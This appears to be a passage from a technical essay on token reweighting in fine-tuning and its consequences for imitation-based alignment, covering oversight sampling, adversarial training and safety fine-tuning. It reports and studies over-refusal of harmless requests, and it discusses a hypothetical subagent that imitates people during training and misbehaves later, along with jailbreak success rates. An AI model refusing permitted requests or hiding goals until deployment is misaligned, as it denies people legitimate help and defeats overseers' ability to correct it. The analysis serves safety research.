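Weights can also differ between tokens in the same answer. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods that weight tokens this way. Let $p$ be the student's current probability for the demonstrated token. Suppose that after the same text, the demonstrator's next token is one of three, chosen 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The last column gives the distribution that a flexible student would learn if it started close to those proportions.

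| Method | Weight on the demonstrated token | What a flexible student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| EAFT | the student's uncertainty about the next token | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| ProFit, with a threshold of 20% | 1 if $p$ is above the threshold, otherwise 0 | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| DFT | $p$ | 100%, 0%, 0% |

EAFT's weight depends on the preceding text and the student's current predictions, so it is the same for all three tokens and the target does not change. The weighting can still change which texts a student with limited capacity predicts better. If the student is completely certain, the weight is zero, so EAFT can also leave a mistake uncorrected.

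DFT changes the target because of how its weight combines with the gradient of log loss. Developers treat the weight as a constant when they compute the gradient, and

$$p\,\nabla(-\ln p) = -\nabla p.$$

Training therefore maximizes the average probability of the demonstrated token, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most common token. Another method, TALR, uses a weight that rises with $p$ above a minimum, so it also favours common tokens.

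Li and colleagues used each method to fine-tune three models on mathematics solutions. Each figure is the average score over five problem sets, with 16 answers sampled per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| EAFT | 14.4 | 22.7 | 19.7 |
| ProFit | 26.9 | 34.4 | 32.7 |
| TALR | 28.1 | 35.8 | 33.9 |
| DFT | 32.8 | 37.5 | 34.7 |

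The three methods that change the target helped a great deal, while EAFT made almost no difference. One likely reason is that a sharper target makes the student concentrate on common tokens, so it makes fewer random errors when it samples an answer. On programming tasks, the same three methods helped the smallest model, made little difference to the 7B model and lowered the average score of Qwen3 4B from 45.7 to between 40.0 and 44.2.

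Li and colleagues point out that weighting a demonstrated token's loss by a nonnegative number can never make that loss lower the token's probability. Their method, SCALE, first fine-tunes the student normally and then freezes what it has learned. A second stage trains small controls that weaken, reverse or amplify the fine-tuned changes for each token, to make the student more certain. SCALE raised the mathematics averages to 37.8, 43.6 and 36.6. But Li and colleagues chose the best of 42 ranges for the controls using scores on the same test problems, so these figures probably overstate SCALE's advantage over DFT.

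## Consequences for alignment plans built on imitating people

Some plans for making AI systems safe rely on training them to act as people would. If a model could imitate people perfectly in every situation, its designer could give rare, dangerous situations more weight in training without making it worse anywhere else. A model that cannot match people has to trade accuracy in some situations for accuracy in others, so putting extra weight on dangerous situations changes how it behaves in ordinary ones.

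### The safety argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. The argument runs as follows:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person.
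4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.
5. So an advanced imitation learner will probably not do this.

They contrast imitation with reinforcement learning over long time spans, which they consider dangerous. Such reinforcement learning trains an agent to be as competent, rather than as human-like, as possible. Cole Wyeth goes further, arguing in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that a faithful simulation of a person could run faster as hardware improved, giving developers an alignment researcher who was both trustworthy and, in effect, superhuman.

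A designer who accepts step 4 may conclude that giving rare dangerous cases a hundred times their natural weight will make the imitator learn them sooner without making the final model worse.

This conclusion needs a stronger premise than step 4. An imitator that matches people in 999 of 1,000 situations imitates them well by most standards, but all its errors could fall in the dangerous situations. Step 1 also has a gap, because it describes people who never had the chance to take control of everyone. Situations where they could have done so have zero weight in the demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine what an imitator would do there.

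Cohen and Hutter devote most of their paper to answering earlier objections, and limited capacity bears on two of them. One is David Krueger's suggestion that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue the goal by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human behaviour is optimal in that sense, and that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell the difference. Their reply is weaker for an imitator that lacks the capacity to represent the human rule, though such an imitator would presumably also be worse at taking over.

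The other objection is that the network might contain a subagent with its own goals, which imitates people during training and misbehaves later. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subagent's only useful job in training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating, and a constant could do that just as well. Training should therefore put the subagent's parameters to better use. If they are right, this kind of failure is less likely in a network with few parameters, because it benefits more from reusing them.

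### When failing is the best imitation

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, alignment researcher Paul Christiano examines whether an imitator can match the person it imitates. He grants that a system that never did anything its user wouldn't do would rule out most catastrophes. But machines and people have different abilities, he argues, and a machine that is superhuman in many ways may still be unable to copy a person exactly.

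In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. The designer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Yet by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person fails that way 5% of the time but never stacks slowly.

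Both directions of KL divergence lead to the same result here. The reverse divergence is $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$ if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. Forward KL, which training with log loss on demonstrations minimizes, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot cannot stack quickly. If we put a large cap on the loss for each demonstration, the successful ones always add the same loss, so only the failed ones can influence what the robot learns.

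Reweighting does not help. Counting each successful demonstration 100 times as much as a failed one increases the loss that the robot cannot reduce, but always failing still minimizes the total. Discarding the failures leaves no demonstration that the robot can copy, so the data no longer favour any behaviour over another.

Christiano concludes that imitation does not guarantee that a system will do only what its user would do. He also concludes that such a guarantee would not even be desirable, since the right behaviour here is one the person never shows. The obvious alternative is to maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible, but maximization has its own dangers, so he still thinks it is worth trying to repair direct imitation.

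### Whether more capacity is the answer

One reply is that the robot's limit is physical and avoidable. As Christiano himself suggests, the person could operate the robot by remote control, so that the demonstrations contain only movements the robot can make. If the person is clumsy at the controls, another AI system could handle the basic movements while the person directs it, and the imitator could learn from the two together.

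The remaining limits are in the model, which a developer can enlarge. Michael Cohen notes in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a theoretical imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models.

Making the imitator larger than the demonstrator works if the demonstrator stays the same. But a plan that aims to go beyond human ability has to do more than copy one unaided person. Developers would train an imitator of a person, let the person use it as an assistant, train a new imitator of the person and assistant together, and repeat. Each new demonstrator then includes the previous imitator, so the imitator must grow every round to stay larger than the demonstrator.

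Suppose the person consults the current assistant ten times before answering each question. The second imitator must reproduce in one answer what took ten consultations with the first. If it succeeds, ten consultations with it are equivalent to 100 with the first, and after another round, ten consultations with the newest imitator are equivalent to 1,000. A network can often find a shorter way to the same answer, but a network of fixed size can represent only a limited set of functions. A demonstrator that keeps improving will eventually do something the network can't represent. From then on, the weights on the training examples affect which parts of the person and assistant's combined behaviour the imitator loses.

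### Refusing dangerous requests with an imperfect flag

Suppose 1% of the requests to an assistant are dangerous, and the human demonstrator refuses exactly those. The imitator must rely on a single flag to decide whether to refuse. The flag appears on 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. The imitator may be limited to this flag because it lacks an input the demonstrator has, or because its network is too small to make a better distinction.

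Under log loss, the imitator learns to match the person's refusal rate on flagged requests and on unflagged ones. Of every 10,000 requests, 90 dangerous and 495 harmless ones are flagged, so the imitator refuses flagged requests with probability $90/585 \approx 15\%$ and unflagged ones with probability 0.1%. It therefore refuses about 14% of dangerous requests and 0.9% of harmless ones. Like the person, it refuses 1% of all requests, but most of the requests it refuses are harmless.

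If each dangerous request counts 99 times, dangerous and harmless requests have equal total weight. The imitator then refuses 95% of flagged requests and 9.5% of the others. The table compares this flag with two better ones.

| Flag appears on | Weight on dangerous requests | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of dangerous, 5% of harmless | 1 | 14% | 0.9% |
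| 90% of dangerous, 5% of harmless | 99 | 86% | 14% |
| 99% of dangerous, 0.5% of harmless | 1 | 66% | 0.3% |
| 99% of dangerous, 0.5% of harmless | 99 | 99% | 1.5% |
| all dangerous, no harmless | any | 100% | 0% |

With the first flag, the weight makes the imitator refuse 72 more dangerous requests in every 10,000, but also about 1,280 more harmless ones. Those extra harmless refusals are a substantial drawback, though they may be worth accepting if the dangerous requests are bad enough. With a perfect flag, the imitator copies the person exactly under any weights, and the designer's reasoning is correct.

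Refusing every request with the first flag would stop 90% of dangerous requests and only 5% of harmless ones, which is better than the weighted imitator on both counts. The unweighted imitator is enough to implement this rule. Its probability of refusing is 15% with the flag and 0.1% without, so the system could refuse whenever that probability exceeds a threshold between the two. It would then refuse nearly 6% of requests, so it would be using a prediction of the person's behavior to make decisions rather than imitating the person.

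### Random checks and chosen questions

Human supervisors also weight the training data when they decide which of a system's answers to check. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes that supervisors label a random subset of cases and keep training the system on the results. Selection happens after the system has acted, so if the system cannot predict which cases will be selected, the checked cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. The training distribution then matches the distribution in use, and with enough labels even a limited model approaches the intended solution, which minimizes loss on that distribution.

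However, random checks are slow to find rare errors. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano describes a harder case, in which a system that imitates human answers handles 100,000 questions a day. A person has time to answer only one of them, and a single unacceptable answer makes it a bad day. If the system gets exactly one question wrong each day, every day is bad, but checking one random question a day would take an average of 100,000 days (about 274 years) to find an error.

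In *Efficient feedback*, he therefore argues for concentrating human attention on the cases most likely to be informative. If the system is undecided between a right predictor and a wrong one, a person's answer to one question on which the two predictors disagree is enough to reject the wrong one. This approach assumes that one of the predictors is known to be good, as *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* states. If none is good, enough questions may lead the system to reject them all.

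With a limited imitator, training on the chosen questions has the same effect as giving them emphasis weights. Importance-weighted active learning can correct for this, but doing so removes the emphasis. If supervisors chose equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests in the flag example, correcting the weights would lower the refusal rate for dangerous requests from 86% back to 14%. Chosen questions are therefore very useful for finding errors, but the designer still has to decide how much each error should count in training.

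### Learning from catastrophes before deployment

One formal proposal combines emphasis on dangerous inputs with a correction. A learner must choose one of several policies, each of which earns a reward and has some chance of causing a catastrophe on each input. Before committing to a policy, it can explore safely, because catastrophes at that stage happen only in simulation or in plans that people review.

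Let $R$ be a policy's average reward, $C$ its average risk of catastrophe, and $\tau$ a small risk tolerance. The policy's payoff is $R - C/\tau$, so with $\tau = 0.001$ each unit of risk cancels out 1,000 units of reward. Estimating this payoff from ordinary inputs takes many samples, because catastrophes are rare and each one changes the estimate a lot.

The learner therefore draws inputs from a guess $\hat q$ about where each policy is most likely to fail. It multiplies the penalty for each such input by $p(x)/\hat q(x)$, where $p$ is the distribution in use, and caps the result:

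$$\text{penalty} = \min\left\{a(b+\epsilon),\;\frac{p(x)}{\hat q(x)}\cdot\frac{C(x)}{\tau}\right\}.$$

Here $b$ is the highest possible reward, $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will accept in the final payoff, and $a$ limits how far the guess may understate the true chance of any failure. If the guess is perfect, so that $a = 1$, and $b = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cap is 1.1. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the payoff's range, so the cap reduces that number by a factor of about 227,000.

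The cap provably does no harm if some policy never causes a catastrophe. The proof is short when the guess is perfect. The safe policy has a payoff of at least 0, so any policy within $\epsilon$ of the best must have a capped payoff above $-\epsilon$. A policy whose penalty reaches the cap has a payoff of at most $b - (b+\epsilon) = -\epsilon$, so it is not within $\epsilon$ of the best. The cap therefore affects only policies that the learner would reject anyway.

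Without a safe policy, the cap can reverse a ranking. Take two policies under the same numbers and a perfect guess.

| Policy | Reward | Risk | True payoff | Capped payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.002 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

Both penalties exceed the cap, so the learner treats the two policies as equally dangerous and selects policy 1 for its higher reward, although policy 1 is two and a half times as risky. Adding a policy that never causes a catastrophe would solve this even if it earned no reward, since its payoff of 0 would be higher than the payoffs of the other two.

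A chatbot usually has a safe policy available, because it can refuse everything, but a car at speed may not. Limited capacity can also rule out a safe policy, if avoiding every catastrophe requires distinctions that no model in the class can make. Another demanding requirement of the method is that the guess must give some weight to every way any of the policies could fail.

### An early test with adversarial examples

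Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022) measured whether training on deliberately difficult examples harms ordinary performance. They trained a 304-million-parameter classifier to filter out any continuation from a story generator in which a character was injured. Contractors then searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to the training data in three rounds. They kept the total at 166,210 examples by removing ordinary ones, and repeated injurious examples up to five times to bring the two classes closer to balance.

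The final classifier was harder to fool. With a tool that suggested changes to the text, contractors took 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Without the tool, they took 44 minutes, up from 20. On 100,033 ordinary examples, 2,447 of them injurious, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. The false alarm rate fell from 25.5% to 24.5%.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of its remaining failures were therefore ones the earlier classifiers shared, which is evidence that the additional examples had not just replaced old errors with new ones.

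The adversarial examples made up only about 11% of the final training data, so the emphasis was mild. The task also tolerated false rejections, because the generator could replace the quarter of harmless sentences that the filter rejected, and raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. When an assistant refuses a harmless question, the person can't get another answer as easily. Two or three misses are too few to show a small change.

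### Safety data and over-refusal

Work from 2025 and 2026 on language models finds a larger drawback, *over-refusal*, or refusing harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. They sampled 64 answers to each jailbreak from a model, then fine-tuned that model on the jailbreaks that most often produced harmful answers, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers. In a second version, they alternated these with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers.

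| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hard jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 3B, before | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hard jailbreaks only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B, with look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

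Limited capacity isn't needed to explain the rows for jailbreaks only, because harmless prompts had zero weight in that training and a model that refused everything suspicious would fit the data well. The rows with look-alikes are more informative about capacity, because a sufficiently capable model could learn to treat both kinds of prompt correctly. But refusals of look-alikes stayed far above their starting level, especially in the smaller model.

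Emphasizing hard jailbreaks also affected the results. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the hardest half of the jailbreaks with a random half and kept the look-alikes, more jailbreaks succeeded against the 8B model (7.9%), but it refused fewer look-alikes (30.0%). This is the trade-off one would expect from a model with limited capacity. But they trained only a small set of added parameters in each model, on only about 2,400 examples, so training for longer or training more parameters might have improved both results.

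*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that a training step that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes the prompts. The model processed toxic and merely toxic-sounding prompts similarly throughout fine-tuning. Over-refusal appeared early in the run, so part of it may come from how training proceeds rather than from what the model can represent.

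Better data can remove much of the problem. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that adding harmless examples matched to requests just across the refusal boundary reduced refusals of harmless requests near the boundary by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in another. The models also refused 3 and 4 points fewer of the requests they should refuse. They evidently had the capacity to learn most of the distinction but had lacked the examples.

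The mix of safety and general data also matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that over-refusal nearly doubled in a Brazilian Portuguese model with a billion parameters when general data fell from 49% to 11% of the mix. The developers had increased the harmful prompts used to generate refusals from 50 to 465 while keeping the amount of general data fixed. About 40% general data gave the best balance, but the test had only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 against over-refusal, chosen after a grid of combinations was tested.

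Adding more safety data at random does not reliably improve even safety. Fine-tuning a model for a particular task tends to weaken its existing safeguards. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that adding random safety examples during such fine-tuning sometimes helped and sometimes made things worse. They got better results by selecting examples for which the model's own answer was furthest from the safe one. With only 1% safety data, attacks on an 8B model succeeded 14% of the time on average, compared with 59% under random selection. A designer who chooses the right examples may therefore need to emphasize safety data much less.

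The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), larger models within a family had fewer false refusals, such as refusing to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", after training that taught them to reason about a request's safety first. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), refusal rates on harmless prompts stayed fairly stable for most models as the number of unsafe training prompts increased, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused more than 20% of harmless prompts after training on nearly 4,000 unsafe ones. It was also the safest model. The preferred answers in that training were all refusals, so the largest model may simply have learned to refuse more thoroughly than the others, since extra capacity helps a model separate harmful from harmless requests only if the training data reward that distinction.

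Comparisons between finished models show the same tension. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between how often models refuse harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones near the boundary. This could reflect how cautious each developer chose to make its model as well as any limit on what the models can distinguish.

The strongest models now rarely make either kind of error on simple requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for its predecessor. Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests, which is within the margin of error of its predecessor's 0.05%. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones, mainly in areas such as chemical weapons and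 cybersecurity. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Cybersecurity remains harder because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Because Claude Fable 5.1 was more capable, Anthropic gave the separate classifiers that screen its requests a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless uses. Widening the margin is a choice of threshold, like refusing every flagged request.

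OpenAI changed the available answers instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits and penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. A model that cannot tell whether a request is dangerous can then give general information without the steps that would enable harm. This answer is tolerable in either case, so telling the two apart matters less. Models trained this way were safer than refusal-trained models on requests with both good and bad uses, and considerably more helpful. A demonstrator who always either refuses or answers in full would never give only general information, so pure imitation would not teach the model to do so, just as it would not teach the robot to stack blocks slowly.

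### An imitator that asks for help

Instead of deciding how to compromise, an imitator could hand the difficult cases back to the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that does this in a world that never resets, where one mistake can change everything afterwards. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

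1. Rank the models by their current probability.
2. Keep each model whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability, and ask the demonstrator to act with whatever probability is left over.

If one kept model gives a 90% chance of refusing a request and another gives 60%, the imitator refuses with probability 60%, answers with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. It never takes an action that any kept model gives zero probability.

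In a small simulation, the demonstrator chose restaurants for three travel agency clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often over time. They also prove that if a bad event would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator always in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the imitator never drops the true model. If the true model has prior probability $w$, the probability that the imitator never drops it is at least $1 - \alpha/w$, which is 90% when $w$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.001.

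The guarantees are very loose. With those values and two possible actions, the theorem shows only that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most about 5 trillion. Its upper bound on the probability of a bad event is below 100% only if the probability of that event when the demonstrator acts has thousands of zeros after the decimal point. The theorems are therefore useful mainly as proof that such an imitator can exist.

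In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano objected that the number of questions could grow in proportion to $1/w$, and $w$ may be unimaginably small for a model of a person. Suppose at every decision one model disagrees with all the others, and on one unknown occasion the disagreeing model is right. The imitator then has to ask every time. Cohen replied that this case is unrealistic, because most wrong models would make different mistakes early on and quickly drop out. Another commenter sketched a method whose number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the total prior probability of malicious models to that of the true one. Christiano thought this ratio might itself be $2^{100}$ or more.

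All the proofs assume realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is one of the imitator's models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many contexts, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person somewhere. They consider it plausible that the imitator would still avoid bad events if the model closest to the demonstrator does, but they don't prove it.

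The flag example shows how asking for help can fail without realizability. Disagreement between models reveals what the imitator has yet to learn, but not an error that all its models share. Suppose the person reads whole requests, but all the imitator's models use only the flag. At first the models disagree, so the imitator asks often. As it collects answers, it keeps only the models that refuse about 15% of flagged requests, because those fit the answers best. These models agree, so the imitator stops asking and then refuses only 14% of dangerous requests.

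The same idea may help with systems that go beyond imitation. In reinforcement learning, developers use a KL penalty to keep a language model close to an earlier one. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty is unreliable when the earlier model is a Bayesian predictor of a person's actions. Such a predictor is uncertain about the person, so it assigns some probability to actions the person would never take. If it assigns one of these actions a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for always taking that action is only $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, although the KL divergence from the person's actual behavior would be infinite.

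One proposal is to stay close to the imitator that asks for help instead. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, so if one kept model rules out an action, the penalty for taking it is infinite. The exact method takes too much computation to use, so developers would need an approximation. That approximation can block a harmful action only if at least one kept model rules it out.
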